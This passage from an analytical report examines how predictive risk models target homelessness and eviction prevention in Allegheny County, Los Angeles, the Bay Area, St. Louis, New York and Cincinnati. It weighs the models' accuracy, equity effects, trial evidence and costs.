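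The county has since replaced the version of the AHA that the study covers. The 2025 update barely changed the racial mix of the top scorers, so the AHA itself may still have a similar effect on the racial gap. But the update left the Alt-AHA without a homelessness model, and the study can't show how this affects the clients who get interviews. The study also gives no baseline for judging the update's effect on women, because Cheng and colleagues adjusted for gender but did not report enrolment by gender.

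### What nobody has measured since

In August 2020, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services promised to check the tool at least monthly for unwarranted differences between groups. There is still no sign of the outside evaluation planned for 2021, and one of the department's web pages still describes the invitation to bid for it as upcoming.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on a newer page that the AHA "has been shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources". The fairness audit it cites tested the tool's predictions before it was used to allocate housing. The best evidence on allocation is the study by Cheng and colleagues, which found more even scores but no clear improvement in who got a place.

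It is also unknown whether the AHA has prevented any of the harms it predicts. Service rates show who got a place, but not whether those people gained more from it than others would have. Lee and colleagues propose a way to measure how much housing helps while still giving priority to people at high risk.

Under this design, the county would assign applicants to queues at random, giving everyone some chance of entering each queue and people at higher risk a better chance of entering the higher ones. It would then fill places as before, working down from the top queue and serving each queue in order of arrival. Two groups of people with the same risk could therefore differ, by chance alone, in how many got housing.

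In an invented example, 200 people have the same risk score, and chance puts 100 of them in the top queue and 100 in the second. Of the 100 in the top queue, 80 get housing and 30 are homeless again within a year. Of the 100 in the second, 20 get housing and 42 are homeless again. The top queue led to 60 more places and 12 fewer returns, so housing prevented about 12 ÷ 60 = 20 returns for every 100 people who got a place because of their queue. Comparing the people who got housing with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who apply in a bad month for jobs, for instance, may face both longer queues and worse prospects.

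Lee and colleagues tested the design on records of 2,317 people, using simulated outcomes in which housing lowered the risk of homelessness by 10 points. The county could still give most places to people at high risk and measure the effect of housing almost as precisely as with a plain lottery. The method can also limit how much the chance of housing differs between demographic groups.

The drawback is that some people would wait behind others with lower scores. The main estimates also assume that only getting housing matters, not how long someone waits for it, which is doubtful for people sleeping outside. If a long wait does lasting damage, people in the lower queue would do worse even when they eventually got a home, and the calculation would overstate the benefit of housing by including some of the harm done by waiting.

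## Los Angeles and the Bay Area: finding people before they lose their homes

Allegheny County's score ranks people who are already homeless. Prevention is harder to target, because the people it aims to help still have homes and most would keep them without help. Two Californian programmes try to find the minority who would lose their homes. In Los Angeles County, staff use a model to search public records for people at high risk, then phone them to offer money and a case manager. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people apply online and receive a risk score based on their answers. Both programmes can reach people before a landlord goes to court, unlike tools that score tenants already facing eviction.

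### The trial in Santa Clara County

Santa Clara County, which includes San José, has run a prevention programme since 2017. Klingmann and Gross (2026) report in *Serving Highest Needs* that Phillips and Sullivan (2025) tested the programme in a randomised trial and found that temporary financial help reduced entries into homelessness. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* that people who got help were nearly 80% less likely to become homeless than the control group.

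But only 4.1% of the control group became homeless. An 80% reduction lowers that to about 0.8%, so helping 100 households prevented about three cases of homelessness. About 96 of the 100 would have stayed housed without the money, though it may have eased other hardships.

If an agency could find 100 households with a 20% risk, and help still cut the risk by 80%, the same number of grants would prevent 16 cases of homelessness. But help may do less for people at higher risk. For example, a man with a serious mental illness who sleeps on his cousin's sofa may lose that place however much the county pays.

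### What the Los Angeles model predicts

*Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (2019), by the California Policy Lab at the University of California and the University of Chicago Poverty Lab, showed that county records could identify people at high risk of homelessness. Los Angeles County then set up the Homelessness Prevention Unit in its Department of Health Services. The unit's model is separate from the system that matches people who are already homeless to housing.

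The model uses the county's Information Hub, which links records from 11 agencies. The records cover health and mental health care, benefits, arrests, probation and homeless services for millions of people since 2010, according to *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* by Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025). The lab considers only people who have recently used county health services and seem to be stably housed. This group includes about 100,000 people, according to the slides *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* by Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2024). The researchers turn each person's records into 580 variables, which the model uses to estimate the person's chance of becoming homeless in the next 18 months.

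A person counts as having become homeless when any county database records it. The records come from homeless services, the health system and the benefits office, which supplies most of them. Blackwell and colleagues followed 1,620 people from the high-risk list for 18 months. Of these, 29.3% had some record of homelessness, but only 4.9% entered a shelter or a street outreach programme. Counting any county record is a much broader measure than the one in Allegheny's newest model, and it may include people who stay with relatives and never use a shelter.

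As in Allegheny, people who avoid public services can look safer than they are. Almost everyone in the group (99.6%) had received food benefits in the previous five years, and about 73% had a homelessness flag from the benefits office in that time. So the model largely finds people who have lost a home before.

### How accurate it is

The lab tested the model on records from 2019. Of the people on the high-risk list, 24% had a record of homelessness within 18 months (the model's precision), compared with 7% of everyone considered. *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, the California Policy Lab's summary of its 2024 report, describes this as nearly 3.5 times the usual rate. The lab's figures for missed cases imply that the list included about 38% of the people who became homeless (the model's recall).

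The predictions seem to have been accurate in use. The average predicted risk of the 1,620 people was about 28%, close to the 29.3% who later had a record of homelessness, although the unit had helped some of the 1,620.

The lab also found that, among people who later became homeless, the model missed 56% of Black people, 63% of white people, 65% of Latino people and 65% of people from other groups. It missed 61% of men and 62% of women. Only the lower rate for Black people differed from the rest by more than chance would explain. The researchers chose not to correct this difference, because discrimination has long put Black people at greater risk of homelessness. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Prevent Homelessness in Los Angeles County*, Jepson (2026) reports that the lab and the county do adjust the model to reduce bias, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate.

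The test counts only homelessness that the county recorded, so if Latino immigrants avoid public offices, for example, the true gap for Latino people would be wider than the published one.

### From a list to a phone call

The lab works with anonymous records, so the county matches its list back to names, addresses and phone numbers, as Smart Cities Dive describes. Analysts then remove people who can't take part because they are already homeless, in jail or under a conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of their affairs. Jepson reports that they make up about a quarter of the list. Because the county's data reach the lab late, the lab correctly identifies some people only after they have lost their homes, too late for prevention.

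Staff then send letters and emails and make phone calls. People who enrol get an average of $6,469 in financial help and four to six months of support from a case manager, who has about 15 clients at a time. The money can go towards rent, food, debts or a car repair. Clients don't need a lease or an eviction notice.

A stranger called Jocelyn Escanuela to say that the county had selected her for $6,000 and a personal assistant. She told the Los Angeles Times that it sounded like a scam and that she doesn't usually answer such calls. Her family was in a long eviction fight at the time, and she had been homeless as a child. Her case manager advised her to move out before she got an eviction on her record, and found her a therapist. Neither Escanuela nor the unit's associate director knows which facts put her on the list, so the caller couldn't have reassured her by explaining why she was chosen.

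Most of the people staff tried to reach in the pilot never enrolled, mainly because staff couldn't contact them. Phones stop working, and people may be in hospital or jail. The unit partly addressed this by building up a specialist outreach team from September 2023, which also contacted other county workers who knew the person. Staff also cut their calls from every three days to once a week for up to three weeks, and found that fewer calls seemed less like a scam. Enrolment rose from 21% of those approached in the pilot to 35% between February 2023 and September 2024, with rates of 43% for families and 30% for single adults.

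The predictions differed modestly between groups, and the outreach stage widened those differences. Readers can use the pilot figures from Blackwell and colleagues to work out how many people in each group enrolled.

| Group | Future homeless people missed by the model (2019 data) | People enrolled, of those approached (2022–23) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 56% | 28% |
| White | 63% | 18% |
| Latino | 65% | 16% |
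| Women | 62% | 27% |
| Men | 61% | 14% |

If staff could call everyone on the list, and people who were going to become homeless enrolled at the same rate as others in their group, the programme would reach about 12 of every 100 Black people and about 6 of every 100 Latino people heading for homelessness. The lab's director, Janey Rountree, told CALÓ News that her team also tests equity at the point of enrolment and considers the programme equitable. The pilot figures are hard to reconcile with that view, and Jepson reports that the low enrolment of Latino men is a continuing concern.

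### The 71% headline

In July 2025, Los Angeles County Health Services' *New Report* (2025) reported that people in the programme were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach within 18 months. The figure comes from the pilot, in which staff tried to reach 1,620 people between May 2022 and February 2023 and enrolled 335. Blackwell and colleagues compared those enrolled with the other 1,285, using regression to adjust for differences in background and past use of county services.

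| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | 71% lower |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | 14% lower (not significant) |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | 43% lower |
| Jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% | 42% lower |
| County emergency or inpatient visit | 15.2% | 16.6% | 8% lower (not significant) |

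In both homelessness results, the gap is about 15 people. Of the 335 people who enrolled, six entered a shelter or outreach programme, compared with about 21 expected at the adjusted rate for the others. About 89 had some record of homelessness, compared with an expected 104. The gap is 71% for the first result and 14% for the second because shelter entry is much rarer. A gap of 15 could also more easily be due to chance when the expected number is 104 than when it is 21, which is why only the shelter result is statistically significant.

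The researchers had already made the broader outcome the main one for the randomised trial, so the 14% is a better guide to what the trial might find. It is also closer to what the model predicts.

Enrolment wasn't random, so neither result shows what the programme caused. People who enrolled were more often women, Black or in families, and fewer had been booked into jail. Regression can adjust for these differences but not for ones missing from the county's data. Blackwell and colleagues give the example of someone in the middle of an eviction, who may be harder to reach and also more likely to become homeless. If such people enrolled less often, the enrolled group would do better even if the programme did nothing. The researchers suspect this kind of difference is behind the results for jail and crisis care, since enrolled people had fewer bookings and crises before the programme too. The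 two groups had similar rates of shelter and outreach use over the previous five years, at 6.0% and 5.5%, so that result is somewhat more reliable.

### A test that used luck

Blackwell and colleagues also looked for a comparison closer to an experiment. During the pilot, managers assigned people to case managers at random, except for families and Spanish speakers, whom they matched with specialists. Some case managers enrolled a much larger share of their people than others did, so whether a person enrolled depended partly on chance.

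The researchers compared people whose case managers had different success rates in enrolling the other people they worked with. When that rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, a person was 12.7 points more likely to enrol and 1.8 points less likely to enter a shelter or outreach programme. The chance of having any record of homelessness was 2.2 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

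This suggests that the unit does some good, but the effect is too large for enrolment alone to explain. If enrolment were the only cause, it would have to lower the risk of shelter or outreach by about 14 percentage points (1.8 ÷ 0.127), but only 4.9% of the whole group had that outcome. The researchers acknowledge that case managers who were good at enrolling people may also have been better at helping them. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

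### What the randomised trial can settle

The trial began in February 2023. Analysts pick people at random from the screened list, and staff contact half of them. The other half never learn that the county considered them, but researchers follow them through their records. The unit serves about 700 people a year from a list of about 10,000, so it could not help most people on the list even without a trial.

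Researchers will compare everyone staff tried to reach with everyone they didn't, which removes the bias in the pilot results. But about 65% of those approached don't enrol, which dilutes any effect. The team therefore planned to enrol about 1,000 people by mid-2025 and follow them for 18 months. It expects results in 2027.

Even a trial of that size may miss a modest effect. If enrolment lowers recorded homelessness by 4.3 points, as in the pilot, and 35% of people enrol, the rate for everyone approached would be only 1.5 points below the control group's. With about 2,900 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the gap would have to be about 2.4 points to be statistically significant, which means enrolment would have to lower homelessness by about 7 points. A result that isn't significant could therefore mean that the help does nothing, or that it helps about as much as the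 pilot suggested.

### Cost and temporary money

The unit spent $8.6 million in 2023–24 and served about 700 households, or $12,286 each. If the programme caused the whole 4.3-point gap in the pilot, it would have to serve about 23 households to keep one from having a record of homelessness, at a cost of about $286,000. If the true effect were 10 points, the cost would be about $123,000. Neither figure includes savings on jail and hospital stays, or the harm to families of losing a home.

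Most of the unit's growth came from $26 million in one-off federal pandemic relief, with smaller amounts from the county and the Hilton Foundation. The county has since had to find its own money, and LAist reported that it set aside $6.3 million for the unit in 2025–26, about a quarter less than the unit spent two years earlier. The draft plan for 2026–27, presented by Los Angeles County (2025), kept the unit at 300 places, paid for by a local sales tax. That may not mean fewer clients, since the Los Angeles Times reported that 250 clients at a time came to about 750 a year.

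The unit now belongs to the county's new Department of Homeless Services and Housing, where it competes with shelters for the same budget. The LA Local reports that officials blamed deep cuts in that budget partly on the loss of temporary state and federal money. Rountree told CALÓ News that the unit would need new funding to continue until the trial ends. If the unit closed, the researchers could still finish their study using county records, but the county might have no programme left to expand.

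### Applying for help in the Bay Area

The non-profit All Home began a regional prevention model in 2021, with an online application system run by another non-profit, Bay Area Community Services. Oakland, San Francisco, and Contra Costa, Napa, Solano and Sonoma counties have used it. Klingmann and Gross, of the California Policy Lab, analysed 54,769 applications from May 2021 to July 2025. All Home paid for the work.

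Applicants must live in the area and have had a recent hardship, such as a loss of income, and their income usually can't be more than half the local median. They answer 14 to 20 questions and get points for things linked to later homelessness, such as living without a lease, having a disability or having children at home. The score is the total of these points, like that of the VI-SPDAT, with no machine learning. The programme gives priority to anyone whose score reaches a threshold and to anyone who has been homeless in the past two years. The second rule makes little difference, because 84% of recently homeless applicants would have reached the threshold anyway.

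Each local programme sets its own threshold for priority based on its budget. When San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%. In Solano and Sonoma, where the threshold was 11 or 12, about four in ten applicants got priority. A family with 9 points might therefore get priority one month and not the next, though its risk was the same.

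Overall, 33,266 applications (61%) got priority. By March 2026, 18,075 of those (54%, or a third of all applications) had led to a payment. Another 5,941 applicants got money without reaching the threshold, most of them in San Francisco before 2023, when pandemic funds were available.

### Who applies, who gets priority and who gets paid

Most applicants are very poor. About 83% have incomes below 30% of the local median, 56% spend more than half their income on housing, and 48% have been homeless before. Women make up 57%, and 39% of applicants have children at home.

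Klingmann and Gross compared applicants with low-income renters in the same places who spend more than half their income on rent. Black people made up 39% of applicants and 21% of these renters. People aged 62 or over made up 15% of applicants and 30% of renters. In San Francisco, Asian people made up 17% of applicants and 31% of renters. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in risk, because past homelessness is more common among Black people and the census data used for the comparison don't record it. Others may be due to language barriers, stigma or fear of the immigration authorities.

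The next two steps change the mix again. Multiplying the two published rates gives the last column of this table.

| Applicants | Got priority | Paid, of those with priority | Paid after getting priority, of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 61% | 60% | 37% |
| White | 59% | 47% | 28% |
| Asian | 49% | 51% | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 75% | 50% | 38% |

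(For people aged 18 to 24, Klingmann and Gross write that 44% of those with priority were paid. Their chart shows 50%, which fits the overall rate they give for this group.)

Asian applicants are less likely than others to get priority, partly because slightly fewer of them have been homeless recently. White applicants do worse mainly at the payment stage. Latino applicants are the most likely to be paid once they have priority, but in Los Angeles, Latino people were among the least likely to enrol. One possible reason is that Latino people who apply already trust the programme, while in Los Angeles the county has to win their trust over the phone.

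Programs can still lose contact with people after they apply. Nearly half the priority applicants had received no money, partly because of old phone numbers, moves out of the area and unanswered messages. People at the highest risk seem to drop out more often. In Oakland, 37% of recently homeless priority applicants got a payment, compared with 55% of other priority applicants. Among the 96 applicants with 21 points or more, 44% got a payment, compared with more than half of those with lower scores.

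Nobody has yet published a test of whether the Bay Area points predict homelessness. One reason to test them is that they include points for children, while most homeless people in the United States are adults without children, and most are men. But families may be underrepresented in shelters because they try harder to avoid them. The lab is now studying whether the payments reduce homelessness, but without random assignment.

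### Who each approach leaves out

The Los Angeles programme can help only people who appear in its health records, and it excludes people under 25 and recent users of homeless services. The Bay Area programmes rely on people hearing about them and filling in a form. In 2019, the Los Angeles list contained 10,672 people and the county's other prevention programmes enrolled 2,522, but only 42 people were in both groups. The overlap is small partly because the model excludes recent users of homeless services. People on the Los Angeles list also have much higher rates of serious mental illness, substance use and jail stays, and the other programmes seldom reach them.

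Not having a lease can also limit the help an applicant gets. According to a statewide survey that Blackwell and colleagues cite in their 2024 slides, only 32% of homeless Californians had a lease before they lost their housing. Every Bay Area programme pays overdue rent, but only some pay for other things such as moving costs. An applicant sleeping in a friend's living room gets points for having no lease, but the programme may have little to offer them. The Los Angeles unit can pay for whatever would let them stay there.

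California seems to be leaning towards the application model. A state law signed in September 2026 requires a prevention plan by July 2028, but San José Spotlight's *State homeless prevention plan modeled on Santa Clara County* (2026) reports that the law includes no money for the programmes themselves. Cities and counties may have to pay, which favours schemes that give small grants and don't search for clients.

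### False alarms among veterans

Outreach could in principle cover far more people than county health patients. Pandey, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, used 2016 health records from 4,276,403 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict who would become homeless for the first time in the following year. Only 1.19% of the patients did.

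The best model at 12 months had an AUC of 0.78. Among the 1% of veterans with the highest predicted risk, 13.8% became homeless, nearly 12 times the average rate. The table shows the published rates applied to all 4.3 million patients, alongside the 2019 list in Los Angeles.

| Group flagged | People flagged | Became homeless | False alarms | Share of all cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, top 1% | 42,800 | 5,900 | 36,900 | 12% |
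| Veterans, top 5% | 213,800 | 14,200 | 199,600 | 28% |
| Los Angeles high-risk list | 10,700 | 2,600 | 8,100 | 38% |

The veterans' model concentrates risk more sharply than the Los Angeles model, whose list had 3.5 times the average rate of homelessness. It still produces more false alarms per correct prediction, because first-time homelessness is so rare among veterans. The model flagged fewer than 1% of the veterans who stayed housed, but in a population of 4.2 million that is still many people. The Los Angeles model has higher precision partly because it starts with a poorer and sicker group, counts repeat homelessness, and follows people for longer.

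More complex models predicted only slightly better. At 12 months, a standard regression caught 10.9% of cases in the top 1% of risk scores, compared with 11.6% for the best model using the same records. Two large language models did no better, though their performance varied less between racial groups. Adding social information, such as housing problems, to the medical records made more of a difference.

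False alarms matter more when the response to them is expensive. At the Los Angeles price of $12,286 per household, serving the whole top 1% of veterans by risk score would cost about $525 million, and 86% of it would go to people who would not have become homeless that year. A phone call costs far less. An agency could use records to choose whom to call, ask a few questions like those in the Bay Area about arrears, leases and threats to evict, and reserve the money for people whose answers confirm the risk. Staff at the Los Angeles unit already talk to people on its list, so the unit could test this on its own clients.

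## Eviction: scoring tenants and buildings

To remove a tenant through the courts, a landlord has to file a case, which puts a name, an address and a date on record. Agencies can see from the filing that a particular household may lose its home. Researchers in Allegheny County used these filings to score tenants and find those who would become homeless. In St. Louis, they scored buildings instead, to decide where outreach workers should knock on doors.

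### How Allegheny County gives out rent help

A tenant in Allegheny County who gets an eviction notice can call the county's helpline for help with the rent. Mediation services and housing organisations also refer people. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff then check the tenant's income and debt and add the tenant to a first-come, first-served waiting list. When the tenant reaches the front, a social worker reviews the request and the tenant has to produce documents. If all is in order, the county pays the overdue rent.

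The wait can last months, during which some tenants lose their homes and others fall further behind. The process also helps only people who know to call. In a typical group of tenants with recent filings, about 75 use homeless services within a year, and about 50 of them never asked for help.

### Scoring everyone with a filing

The researchers started from court records instead of phone calls. For any given date, they included everyone who had an eviction case from the previous four months and was not already homeless. In January 2019, 4,036 people met these criteria, and 70 of them (1.7%) used homeless services in the next 12 months. The model, which is separate from the AHA, estimates the risk of using homeless services within 12 months.

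The data run from January 2012 to August 2023 and cover evictions, rent owed, shelter stays, public benefits, mental health care, emergency-room visits and child welfare. The researchers turned them into about 7,000 variables per person, many of which count the same kind of event over different periods, from three months to five years. They trained more than 5,000 versions of the model, each on records up to a certain date, and tested each on the following year. They used each version to select the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, because the county could help about 100 a month.

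An early version of the model did well because it used information from after the prediction date. Whether the county had a person's real age on file or had to estimate it strongly predicted homelessness. But the database overwrote old entries, so a real age could have been recorded during a later visit to a service. The researchers then kept only the demographic facts that staff collect at every contact.

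They compared the models with simple rules that need no machine learning.

| Way of choosing 100 tenants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 22% |
| Most recent use of homeless services | 15% | 17% |
| Longest wait since a court let the landlord evict | 3% | 3% |
| Random choice | 2% | 2% |

Vajiac and colleagues report that the models outperform the best simple rule by 20% or more. That is about five more correct choices in every 100. The rule is much easier to run and explain, though an agency would still have to link court records to shelter records to use it.

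The longest-wait rule stands in for the county's current process. The paper describes the models as ten times better than this rule, but by its own averages, 20% for the models and 3% for the rule, they are about seven times better. The rule is also a crude stand-in because it ranks every tenant with a court order, while the real waiting list contains only people who asked for help and met the conditions.

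### Tenants who never ask

The paper's best-known figure, 28%, applies only to tenants the current process misses, who make up about two-thirds of those who later become homeless (50 of 75). The random forest would put 28% of these missed tenants, about 14 people, on its list of 100. The rule based on recent homelessness would find 23% (11 or 12 people), and random choice would find 4%.

These figures cover one monthly list. A filing keeps a tenant in the pool for four months, so the same people would often appear on several consecutive lists, and the total for a year would be well below 12 times 14.

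### Who the model finds

The researchers compared recall, the share of tenants who became homeless that a model correctly flagged, by race and gender. Recall for Black tenants was 1.34 times that for white tenants with the random forest and 1.14 times with logistic regression. The researchers wanted a ratio above 1 because Black people are 14% of the county's population but about 60% of the tenants in the data who became homeless.

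Most of that disparity comes from who faces eviction, before any scoring. Black tenants were 55% of the January 2019 pool, and their risk of homelessness was only slightly higher than other tenants' (about 1.8% against 1.6%). The higher recall therefore makes up for unequal eviction rates more than for unequal risk after a filing. That is a defensible aim, but someone who wanted equal recall would consider the result a failure.

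Both models identified women less often than men, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.87, although women made up 61% of the people in the January 2019 pool who became homeless. The AHA's 2025 update also increased men's share of places. Vajiac and colleagues leave it to whoever allocates the money to address the disparity.

The gap is larger between people who have been homeless before and those who have not. The random forest found 55% of the first group and 4% of the second. Under the current process, by contrast, more than 80% of the tenants in the pool who received rent help in September 2021 had never been homeless. Replacing the county's waiting list with the model would have moved most of the money from people facing homelessness for the first time to people who had been homeless before.

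### From a silent test to weekly lists

In September 2022 the researchers ran the model on live data without changing the county's decisions. Of the 100 people it selected, 22 used homeless services within a year, about as many as earlier tests had suggested. Seventeen of the 22 had neither asked for rent help nor received any. This test is the best evidence of the model's accuracy because the outcomes had not yet happened when the model selected people.

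The test could not show whether rent help works for these people. Twelve of the 100 got rent help through the usual route, and four of them still became homeless, compared with 18 of the other 88. Twelve people are too few for a comparison, and they may have been worse off than the rest to begin with.

Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to answer that question. In one design, the county would have made one list of tenants using its current process and another using the model, then helped a random share of each. This would have denied money to some applicants who would normally have got it, so the researchers also considered comparing tenants who happened to call when funds had run out with those who called when money was available.

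The county has kept helping people who apply and added outreach to tenants on the model's list. In the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, team member Baumann (2025) reports that the model was in use by 2025 and produced about 30 names a week. Staff try to reach people through someone they already know, such as a family's child welfare caseworker. A randomised trial of this outreach began in early 2025, but Baumann gives no results.

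In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, the county's chief analytics officer, Katy Collins, reports that many of the people the pilot helped are still in stable housing. That would probably be true without any help, since about 80% of people on the list don't use homeless services in the following year.

In the same article, the department's director, Erin Dalton, says that families with children can often avoid homelessness with financial help, but that the people at highest risk are often entering the mental health crisis system and may need other kinds of support. The 100 tenants the model ranked as highest risk in September 2021 were 100 times as likely as other tenants to have had a mental health crisis in the previous three years. If Dalton is right, paying overdue rent may help the people at the top of the list least. The model also does not account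 for the eligibility rules for rent help, so some of the people it picks may not qualify for a payment.

### Scoring buildings in St. Louis

Outreach workers who go door to door need to know which buildings to visit. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, predicted which properties in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county would have an eviction filing in the next three months. The predictions covered 26,770 residential properties with at least two homes.

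The model uses three sets of facts:

- **Past evictions:** the number of filings at the property in each recent month and quarter.
- **Neighbourhood:** census figures for the surrounding blocks, such as race, age, income, rent and poverty.
- **Owner:** whether the owner is a business, lives on site or lives out of state, how many local properties the owner has, and whether the owner has used one of the lawyers who file the most evictions. This set also includes the number of homes in the property.

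The data on owners took the most work to prepare because one landlord can hold buildings under several company names. The researchers' partners matched names and postal addresses in tax records to identify which properties had the same owner.

Using only past evictions, the best type of model had an AUC of 0.76 for the three months after training. Adding the neighbourhood raised it to 0.84, and adding the owner raised it to 0.89. The full model was just as accurate two years later, after the pandemic, while the AUC of the model that used only past evictions fell to 0.73. An outreach team could probably use the full model for a couple of years without retraining it.

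### Turning scores into routes

The researchers then simulated a team of caseworkers for November 2022 to January 2023. The team visited all 2,299 properties with a predicted risk above 20%. The researchers calculated the total time by allowing six minutes for each home, plus travel along a near-shortest route found by a routing program, at speeds that rose with distance. They gave each alternative plan the same total time. Under one, the team visited the buildings with the most filings in the previous quarter. Under another, the researchers ranked small census areas by their recent filings, and the team visited every rental building in each.

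| How the team chose buildings | Evictions found | Buildings visited | Doors knocked | Doors per eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: all three sets of facts | 936 | 2,299 | 101,119 | 108 |
| Score: past evictions and neighbourhood | 919 | 4,000 | 94,556 | 103 |
| Score: past evictions only | 677 | 1,711 | 101,288 | 150 |
| Areas with most past evictions | 863 | 11,460 | 99,532 | 115 |
| Buildings with most past evictions | 731 | 13,122 | 90,943 | 124 |

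The full score found 8.5% more evictions than going area by area, and 28% more than going to buildings with recent filings. Mashiat and colleagues describe this as reaching more eviction-prone properties, but the numbers seem to be counts of filings, not properties. Their published eviction rates imply that only about 340 of the 2,299 buildings had any filing in those three months, so many of the 936 evictions must have been in the same buildings.

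The simulated team was also large. In earlier canvassing, the researchers' partners knocked on about 35 doors in a six-hour shift. At that pace, 101,119 doors would take about 2,900 shifts, or roughly 44 people working every weekday for three months. The comparison could come out differently for a team of five. It might do best to start with the roughly 260 buildings in the highest risk group, 61% of which had a filing.

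### Why better accuracy need not mean better outreach

Adding the neighbourhood facts raised the AUC for this period from 0.75 to 0.84 and helped the team find 242 more evictions. Adding the owner facts raised the AUC further, to 0.89, but the team found only 17 more evictions. Using the score based only on past evictions, the team found 677 evictions, compared with 731 when they simply counted past evictions.

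A model can improve its AUC by ranking the safest buildings more accurately, but that doesn't help caseworkers who never visit them. The AUC also counts a duplex and a tower block as one building each, although the tower takes far longer to visit.

A team that visits buildings in order of risk score can find fewer eviction filings per hour than one that starts with small buildings. Suppose a tower of 200 flats will probably have three filings, and ten buildings of four flats each will have one between them. At six minutes a door, the tower takes 20 hours, or nearly seven hours per filing. The small buildings take four hours plus perhaps an hour of travel, or five hours per filing. The team would still go to the tower first because it has the higher risk.

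This is also why the two projects judge their models differently. Vajiac and colleagues consider the AUC less meaningful than precision among the 100 people chosen, since each person takes up one of the county's 100 places. Mashiat and colleagues found that the AUC tracked outreach success better than a measure based on precision and recall did. But they compared only a handful of models in one simulation, and the gains from the owner facts show that the AUC tracked outreach success only loosely.

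The area-by-area plan also reached 62% of the buildings the full score picked. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which neighbourhoods have trouble, and a tenants' group could learn that from a map of filings.

The score favours big developments, so tenants in small buildings would see fewer caseworkers. The researchers couldn't check the effect by race or gender because the court files they used don't record either. They have not given the scores to their community partners, and the scores have not led to any door-to-door outreach. J-PAL's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Eviction Prevention for Low-Income Tenants* describes an outreach pilot, run with local housing advocates, that uses similar tenant and property records.

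### Door-knocking in New York

For about ten years, New York City has used data to choose buildings, mainly to find landlords who harass tenants into leaving rent-stabilised flats, where the law limits rent increases. A task force on harassment began work in 2015, but its inspectors kept arriving at buildings that the tenants had already left. The mayor's data analysts then took buildings that were losing rent-stabilised homes and ranked them by warning signs such as complaints about dust, as Gizmodo's *The Algorithm That Could Save Vulnerable New Yorkers From Being Forced Out* recounts. Inspectors often worked on paper, and their findings never went back into the ranking, so the analysts had no systematic way to learn which warning signs were reliable.

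A separate city team, the Tenant Support Unit, knocks on doors to tell tenants about their rights, including free lawyers for low-income tenants in housing court. In *Using machine learning to help vulnerable tenants in New York city*, Ye, Johnson and colleagues (2019) built a model to choose which buildings the team should visit. They estimated from past records, not from fieldwork, that the model could find 59% more buildings with harassment for the same effort.

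In *Tackling Tenant Harassment in New York City*, Copeny, Fu and colleagues report that they first planned to provide a ranked list of buildings for each borough. After following outreach workers around the Bronx, Brooklyn and Harlem, they saw that the first and second buildings on a list could be far apart, so they switched to clusters of high-risk buildings.

Since October 2025, the city has used a different model, the Tenant Harassment Risk Model, to guide weekly door-knocking, according to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). It combines several linear regressions into scores from 0 to 100 for construction, eviction, financial distress, physical distress and overall risk. Its data include eviction filings, building violations, complaints and building finances. The outreach unit receives scores only for buildings with at least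 11 homes, at least half of them rent-regulated.

The NYC Public Engagement Unit (2025) counted more than 27,000 New Yorkers helped through tenant outreach, casework and calls in the first 11 months of 2025. The total doesn't show how many of them lived in buildings the model chose, and most of those months came before the model was in use. The city has published no figure for harassment or evictions prevented.

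New York also scores families for housing help. Its child welfare agency has 100 housing vouchers for families who receive its support services. Since 2023, a model has estimated which of these families are most likely to apply for a homeless shelter within 12 months. Staff use the model's list as one of several ways to find families to consider.

### Cincinnati calls before the landlord files

In Cincinnati, the non-profit Strategies to End Homelessness tries to reach families before they get an eviction notice. Hoodline's *Hundreds of Cincy Families Forced Outside as Hamilton County Scrambles for Fix* (2026) reports that the non-profit's model combines public eviction filings with homelessness records and data from partner agencies. The city provided just over $2 million, and the service began in July 2024.

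The first list named 48,226 households. Staff kept those inside the city limits, removed any that were already homeless, had a notice or had no children under 18, and took the top fifth by risk, which left 5,196. In its first year, the programme served 52 households, or one for every 100 on the shortened list, according to Strategies to End Homelessness' *Housing Stability Collaborative*.

Old contact details were one cause, as in Los Angeles, and the partner agencies also approached people in different ways. Strategies to End Homelessness also found that people responded well to an offer to "promote housing stability" but badly to hearing that they were at risk of eviction, even though that risk was why outreach workers were calling.

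Of the families served, 95% kept stable housing, and the average household needed $679. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have kept their homes without help, as most households did in Santa Clara County's trial. *Predictive Analytics*, from LEO, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, describes a randomised trial that will compare families who get up to three months of support with families referred to other local services. The trial was due to start in April 2026.

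### Tenant groups and lawyers

Tenant organisers want the same information so they can find neighbours who share a landlord or a problem and can act together. In *Empowering targeted tenant organizing*, Gottsegen and Williams of Drexel University forecast housing insecurity by location for organisers like the Philadelphia Tenants Union, using public facts such as a building's density, assessed value and permits. The non-profit JustFix builds data tools that help New York tenants take action over harassment and wrongful eviction, while Heat Seek combines temperature readings with city data to find tenants at risk, according to a New York City publication. Neither account measures how many tenants kept their homes as a result.

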